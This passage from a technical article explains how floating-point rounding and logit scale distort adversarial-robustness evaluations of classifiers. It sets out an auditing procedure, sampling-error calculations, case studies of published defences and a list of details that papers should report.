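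Adding a little random noise to the image solves this. If the clean logits are (2, 0) and the noise reduces the gap between them to 1.999, then q − p is about (−0.0001, 0.0001). The gradient is tiny, but an attack step that follows its signs narrows the gap further.

If the noise had increased the gap to 2.001, the signs would be reversed, and the attack would also increase the divergence, but by making the model more confident in the right answer. Close to the clean image, reversing the noise reverses the gradient, so to a first approximation, half of all random starts lead to a first step that lowers cross-entropy. Later steps can correct this in a nonlinear, many-class model, but not in a linear two-class one. Starting the attack with cross-entropy would remove the ambiguity in direction.

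Rounding error can hide a missing random start. Standard libraries return noise for identical logits, and that noise is enough to give a sign-based attack its first step. Once the image has moved, the next gradient is no longer just noise. The corrected loss of Barron and colleagues returns exactly zero for identical logits, so a program that relied on the noise would stop working if it switched to that loss.

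They also tested how the noise affects weight updates. They copied a trained network's weights into a second network and trained the copy to match the original, so the correct gradient was zero from the start. In bfloat16, rounding noise of about 10⁻³ drove the copy away from the original and reduced its test accuracy. In float32, noise of about 10⁻⁸ caused only a brief rise in the divergence.

To remove the noise, Barron and colleagues compute q − p from the difference between the two sets of logits, u:

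d_k = u_k − Σ_i p_i u_i

s_k = d_k − log1p( Σ_i p_i · expm1(d_i) )

q_k − p_k = p_k · expm1(s_k)

Where |s_k| ≥ 1, they subtract the probabilities directly, since cancellation is not a problem there. They then adjust the entries to sum to zero. This function treats p as fixed, which suits the inner attack. The outer loss of TRADES also trains the clean prediction, so it needs a further gradient through p.

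A random start can also be so small that rounding removes it. For example, a program might add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to pixels between 0 and 1. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, about one brightness level, so most of the noise on bright pixels rounds away. Mixed-precision software can round the image this way just before the first convolution, even if the program stores it in float32. Starting from a random point anywhere in the perturbation budget avoids the problem.

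### Why MMA training uses log-sum-exp

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which introduced the log-odds loss, applies to each correctly classified image the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, then trains on the perturbed image. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, lowering the loss on the perturbed image moves the original image farther from the decision boundary.

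The jumps in the margin loss's gradient, which motivated replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp, can disrupt weight updates. If two wrong logits are nearly equal, one update may push the larger below the smaller, so that the next update acts only on the other class, and the updates keep alternating between the two. With log-sum-exp, each update lowers both logits at once.

The log-odds loss also keeps the weight update numerically safe. Ding and colleagues search for the point where this loss is zero, which is where p_y equals one half. They then update the weights using cross-entropy, whose gradient is 1 − p_y times that of the log-odds loss. This factor is one half at the chosen point and larger for images that the model misclassifies from the start, because their p_y is below one half. If the search succeeds, high confidence cannot make any of the gradients in the weight update vanish.

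The log-odds loss gives a slightly conservative estimate of the boundary because, with ten classes, it can be zero while the true logit still leads the next-largest logit by up to 2.20. The search begins at the clean image, where the model may be very confident, so it should use the log-odds loss there too.

### How training sets the logit scale

Training determines the size of a model's logits, which in turn determines whether absorption or underflow occurs in a later evaluation. Prieto and colleagues explain why cross-entropy makes logits grow. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.33.

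They call this direction naïve loss minimization. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the weight updates of the output layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 with this direction. The logits grew until the true-class gradients disappeared (the softmax collapse described earlier), and performance on unseen examples stopped improving. This happened sooner in float32 than in float64. When they set the true-class gradients to zero by hand, learning stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradients were the cause.

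Adversarial training usually slows this growth. If the attack makes the model misclassify some training images, scaling up the logits increases the loss on those images. This is consistent with the TRADES model's modest gaps. Adversarial training no longer slows the growth if the model learns to classify every perturbed training image correctly, or if the inner attack stops working.

The optimizer also affects where the growth ends. Barron and colleagues found that, with weight decay, Adam stops increasing the true logit's lead over the log-sum-exp of the other logits at about log(1/ε_A), where ε_A is the small constant in Adam's denominator. For the usual ε_A of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 18.4, close to the lead of 17.9 reached with their corrected loss. With an ε_A of 10⁻¹², the predicted limit was 27.6 and the lead ended at 27.4. Without weight decay, the lead kept growing.

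A more stable training loss can therefore make a later evaluation less reliable. The lead of 17.9 exceeds the float32 absorption threshold of 16.64, so an attack using a standard cross-entropy function would lose the true-class gradient. StableMax, which Prieto and colleagues proposed as a replacement for softmax, raises the risk much more. It replaces exp(x) with x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x, which avoids extreme exponentials but lets the logits grow. In Barron and colleagues' tests, the final lead was between about 2,300 and 21,000. An ordinary cross-entropy attack on these models would have no gradient even in float64, but the margin loss would still work.

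Softmax collapse may also affect true robustness. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became more robust long after they had fitted their training data. If collapse ends learning before then, the model could miss this gain, while its large logits make it look more robust than it is. Neither group attacked its models, so this remains a prediction.

### Penalties and bounds on the logits

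In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) analyze several ways to keep logits small and prove that cross-entropy with one-hot labels has no finite optimum for a model flexible enough to fit every training example. Label smoothing, which moves a share α of the target probability to the wrong classes, makes the optimum finite. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap between the correct class's logit and each other logit is log(81), or about 4.39.

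Logit squeezing adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖z‖² to the loss. At the optimum, the true logit is (1 − p_y)/λ and each wrong logit is −p_k/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, these equations give a gap of 5.2 between the true logit and each wrong one. The gap grows slowly as λ shrinks and stays below 16.64 for any λ above about 4 × 10⁻⁸. These are optima on the training data, so an evaluator still has to measure the gaps on the test images.

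Numerically stable arithmetic does not make a model robust. Kanai and colleagues cite a study in which logit squeezing seemed mostly to mask gradients, though it also slightly improved robustness against gradient-free attacks. With logit gaps of about 5, float32 underflow cannot cause that masking, so the cause must be the shape of the loss around the image.

They also tried limiting the logits by applying tanh before the softmax. This keeps the logits small, but cross-entropy then pushes the tanh inputs towards infinity, which moves the saturation one layer back. In float32, tanh(x) rounds to 1 once x passes about 9, and its computed slope becomes exactly zero. If all the logits saturate, the margin loss fails as well, because no gradient reaches the earlier layers. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, these models were vulnerable when the tanh inputs were large.

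Kanai and colleagues' own alternative is a function that rises to a maximum and then falls, so its ideal input is finite. But the slope at a maximum is zero. Differentiating their formula gives two turning points, at about ±2.4, and a perfectly trained model would have every input to this function at one of them. The model's gradient with respect to the pixels would then be zero even in exact arithmetic. Real training probably stops short of this, and they also used two gradient-free attacks, so their results are more credible than if they had used only PGD.

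*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the growth to the softmax, which makes the loss depend only on differences between logits. The paper replaces cross-entropy with the squared distance between an image's features and a fixed centre for its class. This distance reaches zero at a finite point.

Finite logits can still be large. If a model uses negative squared distances to class centres as its logits, the gap between the top two logits at a class centre equals the squared distance to the nearest other centre. Centres only 11 units apart give a gap of 121, and exp(−121) underflows to zero in float32.

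*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* instead normalizes both the features and the weights of the last layer, so the logits depend on the angle between them. Without normalization, images with long feature vectors dominate the weight update, which makes those vectors longer. Hypersphere embedding is the defence whose logit gaps Yu and Xu found to be below 1.

### Mixed precision and loss scaling

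Mixed-precision training runs most of a network in a 16-bit format to save time and memory, and keeps sensitive operations such as softmax and logarithms in float32. With float16, small gradients can still underflow when they pass from the loss back into the network. Loss scaling prevents much of this by multiplying the loss by a large number S, often a power of two, before the backward pass and dividing the weight gradients by S before the update.

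With a logit gap of 14 and a batch of 128 images, the runner-up's gradient entry is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, which float16 rounds to zero. A loss scale of S = 65,536 raises it to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, which float16 can represent. Loss scaling cannot restore an entry that was already zero, so it does not fix absorption in p_y − 1 or underflow inside the softmax.

The inner attack needs loss scaling as much as the weight update does, but a sign-based attack doesn't have to divide by S afterwards. It may need a smaller S, though. Attack code often sums the loss over the batch instead of averaging it, so a confidently misclassified image has gradient entries close to 1 and −1. If S is 65,536, the scaled entries exceed the largest float16 number, 65,504, in magnitude and can become infinite.

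Converting the entire program to float16, including the loss, also makes the constants in MART ineffective. Float16 rounds 1.0001 to 1 and 10⁻¹² to 0, so the loss can again take the logarithm of zero. The official MART code repository lists PyTorch 1.3.1, which predates PyTorch's built-in mixed precision, so the original models probably did not have this problem.

Bfloat16 normally needs no loss scaling, but it is more prone to absorption. When Barron and colleagues passed bfloat16 logits to standard cross-entropy, average test accuracy on modular addition was 93.3%, compared with 100% for their corrected loss. That experiment involved no adversarial examples, but in adversarial training the same error would affect both the attack and the weight update.

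Dynamic loss scaling can also hide a faulty loss. When the program finds an infinite or NaN gradient, it treats S as too large, skips the weight update and reduces S. If the real cause is a logarithm of zero, a smaller S does not help, and the same images cause another skipped update the next time they appear. Repeated reductions can make S so small that even ordinary gradients underflow. Training then continues without crashing, but the model learns less and less, so the training log should record the number of skipped updates and the value of S.

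## Re-testing a reported robustness gain

A paper that proposes a defence usually reports a gain over an older model, for example 60% robust accuracy instead of 55%. If the attack misses more adversarial examples on the new model than on the old one, some or all of that gain is a measurement error. An auditor can check this by running a series of attacks, changing one thing each time to identify the cause of any fall in accuracy.

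### The order of the tests

| Test | What changes | What a large fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the published attack | Nothing | A different checkpoint, budget or preprocessing |
| Replace cross-entropy with the log-odds loss | Only the arithmetic | Rounding or underflow in the loss |
| Multiply and divide the logits by constants | The arithmetic and, with three or more classes, the direction | Rounding or a poor objective, depending on how the log-odds loss behaves at the same scale |
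| Use the margin loss, DLR and targeted losses | The objective | A poor objective, if the log-odds loss made no difference |
| Run a gradient-free attack | No backpropagation | Masking inside the network, if all the losses above failed |
| Count only images that survive every attack | No new attack | Different attacks succeed on different images |

The auditor should start from the original checkpoint, because retraining gives a slightly different model. The perturbation budget must also match exactly. Many CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255. If the auditor cannot reproduce the published number within sampling error, they have to find the reason before continuing, because every later comparison starts from that number.

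In Croce and Hein's tests, the neural level sets model kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Its authors had claimed 43.17%, which was about three percentage points too high. They had not relied on APGD with cross-entropy, the attack that overestimated the model's robustness by almost 40 points.

The next test uses the log-odds loss because, in exact arithmetic, an attack takes the same steps with it as with cross-entropy. If accuracy is much lower with the log-odds loss from the same starting points, the original loss has failed numerically.

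Multiplying the logits by a positive constant a can change both the rounding errors and the direction of the attack. To separate these effects, the auditor can run cross-entropy and the log-odds loss at every scale. At scale a, the log-odds loss divided by a is

L_a = (1/a) · LSE over i≠y of (a · z_i) − z_y

The exact gradient of the log-odds loss L_a has the same direction as that of cross-entropy on logits scaled by a. As a grows, L_a approaches the margin loss. As a approaches zero, its gradient gives every wrong class the same weight. If an attack with cross-entropy leaves a higher accuracy than one with the log-odds loss at the same scale, the difference comes from rounding. Accuracy that varies with a is due to the objective if the two losses agree at every scale.

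The scales should include values below and above 1, since a very confident model's logits need to be reduced and tiny logits may need to be increased. Powers of two, such as those from 1/1,024 to 128, are convenient because multiplying by them normally adds no rounding error.

An auditor who switches to other objectives should keep the number of attempts the same. A targeted attack on nine classes has nine chances to succeed, so to compare it fairly, the untargeted attack should have nine random starts.

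A gradient-free attack is mainly useful for detecting masked gradients. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack is usually weaker than attacks that use gradients. For TRADES, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 59.43% under Square Attack and 55.28% under APGD on cross-entropy. But for neural level sets, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 47.99%, more than 30 points below the cross-entropy result, which is a clear sign of masked gradients.

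This check can also miss a problem. On a model that Wang and Zhang published in 2019, accuracy was 59.09% under the cross-entropy attack and 64.22% under Square Attack, so the gradients looked healthy. But accuracy was only 33.61% under targeted DLR and 31.19% under FAB.

For the same model, 29.35% of images survived all four attacks in AutoAttack, almost two points below the figure for the best single attack. Before counting a success, the auditor should check that the unmodified model, in its normal number format, misclassifies the saved image and that the change is within the budget. An adversarial example that passes both checks is valid even if the attack that found it used rescaled logits or float64.

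Adding an attack to this combined count can never raise the accuracy, and even repeating the same attack with a new random start will usually lower it a little. The combined count is therefore the right final figure, but you need the separate runs to tell which change lowered the accuracy.

The baseline needs the same tests as the new model, with the same scales and number of attempts. Trying ten scales on the new model and only one on the baseline would bias the comparison against the new model.

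### Sampling error and paired counts

If a model has robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either way. With the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. Comparing two models on separate samples of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, which is as large as many published gains.

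Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about the difference. Let b be the number of images on which only the new model survives and c the number on which only the baseline survives. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose n is 1,000, b is 60 and c is 30. The gain is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.94. If the models were equally robust, each of the 90 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, so b should be about 45, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The observed 60 is 3.2 standard deviations above that. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the same gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

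Paired counts measure the uncertainty from the choice of images, but not the variation between training runs. They can show that one checkpoint is more robust than another under the attacks used. A claim about the training method requires several models trained with each method.

### Five CIFAR-10 defences

Yu and Xu's main table lets readers follow part of this audit on published models. The table below gives robust accuracy for five of them under 100-step PGD with three losses, then the lowest known accuracy from RobustBench. MIFPE is cross-entropy on logits rescaled to a fixed gap. The unlabeled-data model comes from Carmon and colleagues, who added images without human labels to adversarial training.

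| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | Lowest known | Fall from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.06% | 39.77% | 39.35 points |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 61.43% | 55.35% | 53.85% | 53.74% | 7.69 points |
| MART | 87.50% | 61.60% | 58.03% | 56.88% | 56.29% | 5.31 points |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.22% | 53.08% | 2.13 points |
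| Unlabeled data | 89.69% | 61.60% | 60.47% | 59.72% | 59.53% | 2.07 points |

Of the 19 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and Xu tested under the ℓ∞ norm, the neural level sets model has the highest accuracy with cross-entropy but the lowest in the final column.

Numerical error explains nearly all of the model's fall in robust accuracy. Its logit gaps run into the thousands, and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss accounts for 39.05 of the 39.35 points. Results from GAMA-PGD, an attack whose loss uses softmax probabilities, support this explanation. GAMA-PGD left 79.69% accuracy on this model, although it beat the margin loss on every other model in the table above. The problem also affects FGSM, a single-step attack, which left 79.83% with its original loss and 49.76% with MIFPE.

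Croce and Hein confirmed the cause with a rescaling experiment. As they divided the logits by larger factors, up to 1,000, the share of zeros in the gradient fell from almost 100% and the attack became much more effective.

Yu and Xu measured gaps of 5,000 to 25,000, which indicate how large the divisor has to be. Dividing by 10 leaves gaps of 500 to 2,500, still far above the underflow threshold of float32. Dividing by 100 leaves 50 to 250, so the gradient returns for some images. Dividing by 1,000 leaves 5 to 25, which avoids underflow for all of them, although the largest gaps still exceed the absorption threshold. An auditor who tried only a factor of 10 could wrongly rule out a problem with the logit scale.

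Hypersphere embedding has the opposite problem of small gaps. They are below 1, so neither absorption nor underflow can explain the 7.69-point fall in accuracy. If its logits are cosines of angles, as the method's design suggests, they all lie between −1 and 1, and the softmax can give one wrong class at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. The cross-entropy gradient therefore spreads over many wrong classes, including some that the attack is unlikely to reach. MIFPE scales up the logits, which concentrates the gradient on the nearest wrong class and brings accuracy within 0.11 points of the lowest known figure. The objective is the likely cause of the fall, and running the log-odds loss on the original logits would test this.

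The objective also explains most of the smaller fall for TRADES, whose results barely depend on the number format. When Yu and Xu added momentum and a shrinking step size to the attack, the cross-entropy result fell only from 55.46% to 55.21%, but changing the loss to MIFPE lowered it to 53.22%. The RobustBench figure is another 0.14 points lower, probably because it comes from more steps and attacks.

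MART and the unlabeled-data model tie at 61.60% under cross-entropy but end up 3.24 points apart. With 10,000 images and no paired counts, the standard error of that difference is at most about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Switching to the margin loss lowers MART's accuracy by 3.57 points and the other model's by 1.13, so cross-entropy overstates MART's robustness more.

One possible reason is that MART's training loss puts an extra penalty on the most likely wrong class. This could even out the wrong-class probabilities and spread the cross-entropy gradient over more of those classes. But Yu and Xu did not publish logit gaps for these two models, so the table alone is not enough to rule out rounding.

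The comparison between hypersphere embedding and TRADES shows why an audit has to include the baseline. Hypersphere embedding leads by 6.22 points under cross-entropy but by only 0.66 points under the strongest attacks, which is less than one standard error for independent samples. TRADES was also tested with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255, which favours it a little. The two totals are not enough to determine whether any of the gain is real.

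Two captions in Yu and Xu's smaller tables appear to be swapped, so anyone citing them should check the model names. The table that adds MIFPE to four existing attacks is labeled TRADES, but its PGD result of 40.06% is the level sets figure from the main table, and its AutoAttack result of 40.22% matches what Croce and Hein found for level sets. The table on momentum and step size is labeled neural level sets, but its last row repeats the four TRADES results exactly. This section assigns the FGSM and momentum figures above to models based on the results rather than the captions.

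The main table contains at least two other suspicious entries. It lists the lowest known accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-18 as 18.95%, which is far below the 25.40% that MIFPE reached and the same as the figure for a CIFAR-100 model. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* repeats this number. For the MNIST model of Madry and colleagues, Yu and Xu list the same clean accuracy (99.35%) and lowest known accuracy (90.85%) as for the level sets model, whereas Croce and Hein give 98.53% and 88.50%.

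### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early defence whose reported gain did not hold under a different attack. It trains a network at a high temperature on the probabilities output by an earlier network, instead of ordinary labels, and then removes the temperature. In its inventors' tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM.

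That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence on MNIST. They started from the attack the inventors had used, which repeatedly picks two pixels by their gradients and turns them fully on or off, up to 112 pixels. With a temperature of 100, it succeeded on 0.45% of attempts. They then divided the logits by the temperature inside the attack, took gradients of the resulting softmax, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average.

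Carlini and Wagner also ran the new attack on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. If anything, the distilled network was easier to attack. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

Their explanation of why the attack originally failed is only partly convincing. The published attack used gradients of the logits, and they argue that larger logits worsened a flaw in how it chose pixels. But the attack multiplies two sums of logit gradients and picks the pixels with the largest product. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the choice of pixels unchanged, so scale alone cannot have made this version fail.

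A footnote gives a better explanation. The inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had attacked distilled networks using the softmax output, whose gradients do vanish when the logits are very large. Carlini and Wagner's later attack on the logits succeeded, which fits this explanation.

### GAIRAT and the direction of rescaling

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives more weight to training images that an attack can easily push across the decision boundary. It measures how easily by counting the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify each image. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the many images that resist the attack would otherwise dominate training and lead to overfitting. The weighting begins after 30 epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

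In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied a GAIRAT model's logits by 10 and then attacked it. They did the same to models from standard adversarial training and from friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples. Their attacks included PGD-20, which takes 20 steps from one random start, and PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts.

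| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT leads standard training by seven points under PGD-20, but trails it by 2.8 points if each model is evaluated on the stronger of its two PGD-20 attacks. Comparing all the models at the larger scale would exaggerate that gap to 8.7 points, because rescaling weakens the attack on the baselines.

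Hitaj and colleagues attribute the lower GAIRAT accuracy to a restored gradient and cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment as support. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, whereas this attack multiplies them. Multiplying can only make absorption and underflow more likely, and PGD ignores the size of the gradient. A change in the gradient's direction is a better explanation, because larger logits make cross-entropy concentrate on the most likely wrong class, as the margin loss does. GAIRAT's reported robustness therefore seems to come from a poor attack objective.

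The baseline results probably come from rounding. After multiplication by 10, an original gap of 1.7 exceeds the float32 absorption threshold, and an original gap of about 9 to 10 is enough to cause underflow. In exact arithmetic, the rescaled attack would behave much like an attack on the margin loss, so it would be unlikely to raise the friendly model's accuracy by 22 points.

Running PGD for more steps did not expose the weakness in GAIRAT. Hitaj and colleagues point out that even 200 small steps barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so the attack seemed to have converged.

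Rescaled cross-entropy cannot replace the other tests either. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested several defences at scales of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and of MAIL, another reweighting method, tended to fall as the scale grew. The paper's own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy of the defences tested under this attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy further. Ranking defences by their accuracy under rescaled PGD can therefore penalize one whose accuracy under PGD was less inflated to begin with.

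### Miscalibrated text classifiers

The scale of the logits can also mislead attacks that never compute a gradient. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied text classifiers, which are miscalibrated if their confidence does not match how often they are right. The researchers changed only the test-time temperature of a DeBERTa language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its predictions on clean text stayed the same, with an accuracy of 88.96%.

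| Model | Average confidence on clean text | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 17.82% | 20.11% |
| Made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.35% | 65.60% |
| Made underconfident | 50.00007% | 20.98% | 32.18% |
| Trained with DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.54% | 66.73% |

TextFooler replaces words and DeepWordBug changes characters. Both look for edits that lower the probability of the true class. The overconfident model appears about three times as robust as the original, even though the two assign the same label to every text.

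Raina and colleagues explain that a narrow range of confidence gives the attacker a noisy signal. With two classes, much of this noise must come from rounding. The probability of the true class rises with its logit lead at any temperature, so in exact arithmetic every temperature ranks the possible edits in the same order. An attack that uses only this ranking would therefore choose the same edits at every temperature. In float32, however, many different edits can produce a probability of exactly 1, and the attack can't rank them against each other.

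Rounding causes the same problem for the underconfident model, whose average confidence is only 7 × 10⁻⁷ above one half. Float32 has about a dozen values in that interval. Some attacks also combine changes in probability with other scores, and for those the temperature could matter even without rounding.

The last row of the table shows Danskin Descent Direction adversarial training (DDi-AT), a real training method that was not designed to distort confidence. DDi-AT normalizes gradients during training, and Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to that step. When they added gradient normalization to a model trained with ordinary PGD, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.92% to 58.02%. They report that simple recalibration removed most of these gains, and that an attacker who optimizes the temperature removes practically all of them.

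### Two cases from 2026

New work still reports models that resist attacks using cross-entropy but fail under attacks using other losses. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou et al., March 2026) proposed a training method called ConjMask. For images that the model misclassifies or is unsure about, ConjMask finds the pixels where the product of the pixel value and the gradient is largest, and blends them with random noise. After training, the model receives normal images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. LogitReg is an added penalty on the spread of the logits.

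| Model and training | Clean | PGD-20, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |

ConjMask would seem to beat TRADES by 33 points on ResNet-18 if evaluated with cross-entropy alone, but it has almost no robustness under DLR. Zhang and colleagues report this and present the method as a test of their theory, not as a complete defence. They say the results differ because ConjMask acts on the gradient of cross-entropy and leaves other directions of attack open.

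Very large logits are another possible explanation. Penalizing the spread of the logits roughly halved accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, from 77.02% to 36.92%, as expected if confidence had been masking the gradient. But the penalty also raised accuracy under DLR, so it must have changed more than the logits' scale. Measuring the logit gaps, counting zero gradients and running the attack once with the log-odds loss would show how much of the effect comes from floating-point error. Training can build large logits into the weights, as it did with distillation, so the paper's assurance that nothing hides the gradient at test time does not rule out this explanation.

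The version with LogitReg also shows why the final count has to combine attacks. Its accuracy under DLR is 43.29%, slightly above the TRADES result, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two as close. But APGD with cross-entropy lowers its accuracy to 36.92%, so the combined accuracy can be no higher than that. PGD-20 uses the same loss and leaves 62.71%, which suggests that the search on this model is difficult and that stronger attacks could lower the accuracy further.

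The second case affects the gradient-free attacks that auditors use as a cross-check. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) proposed multiplying the logits by a new random number for each query. The predicted class never changes, but the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the input. An attack that compares scores between queries then accepts useless changes to the input and rejects useful ones.

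On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on all the images. With random factors between 0.5 and 1,000, it succeeded on 43.05%. An auditor who trusted this result would conclude that more than half of the images were robust, although the underlying network had not changed. Cross-entropy PGD could fail on the same model because a large factor makes its gradient underflow, but the margin loss would still work.

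Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages several queries. In a separate test on 2,000 images with the same range of factors, averaging ten queries per step raised Square Attack's success rate only from 36.34% to 42.53%. With factors between 0.5 and 10, averaging raised it from 40.48% to 55.48%.

There are also alternatives to averaging. In their setting the model returns the scaled logits, so the DLR loss would cancel the random factor in every query of a gradient-free attack, apart from rounding. They do not report such a test. An auditor with access to the model could more simply remove the random factor before the attack and restore it only for the final check of the predicted class.

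Dashtbani and colleagues present their method as a defence against attackers who see only the model's scores, and acknowledge that it does little against label-only attacks, which use only the predicted class. A label-only attack is therefore a useful second cross-check whenever a model alters its scores, though it usually needs many more queries.

AAA, an older defence, alters the scores without randomness, reshaping them so that the attacker's loss slopes the wrong way in places. Square Attack succeeded against it on 45.80% of images. When Dashtbani and colleagues made the attack reverse direction after every ten failed attempts, the success rate rose to 81.42%.

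### What to report

A description such as "PGD-20 with cross-entropy" omits most of the details that caused these errors. Papers should report four of them with every robustness result, for both the baseline and the new model.

| Detail | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | The formula as coded, whether it takes logits or probabilities, and any clamps or added constants | LSE over the wrong classes minus z_y, from logits, no constants |
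| Precision | The number format of the network, the loss and the gradient, and whether TF32 was on | float32 throughout, TF32 off for convolutions and matrix multiplications |
| Batch reduction | Sum or mean, and the batch size | Sum over 128 images |
| Logit scale | Any temperature or random factor, the spread of logit gaps on clean images, and the scales tried in the attack | No temperature; median gap 4.1, largest 11.8; scales from 1/1,024 to 128 |

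The report should also list each attack's result alongside the combined figure, with the number of steps and random starts. If it also identifies which images each model still classified correctly under each attack, readers can calculate the paired counts themselves. Anyone who later develops a stronger attack then needs to run it only on the images that no earlier attack caused the model to misclassify.
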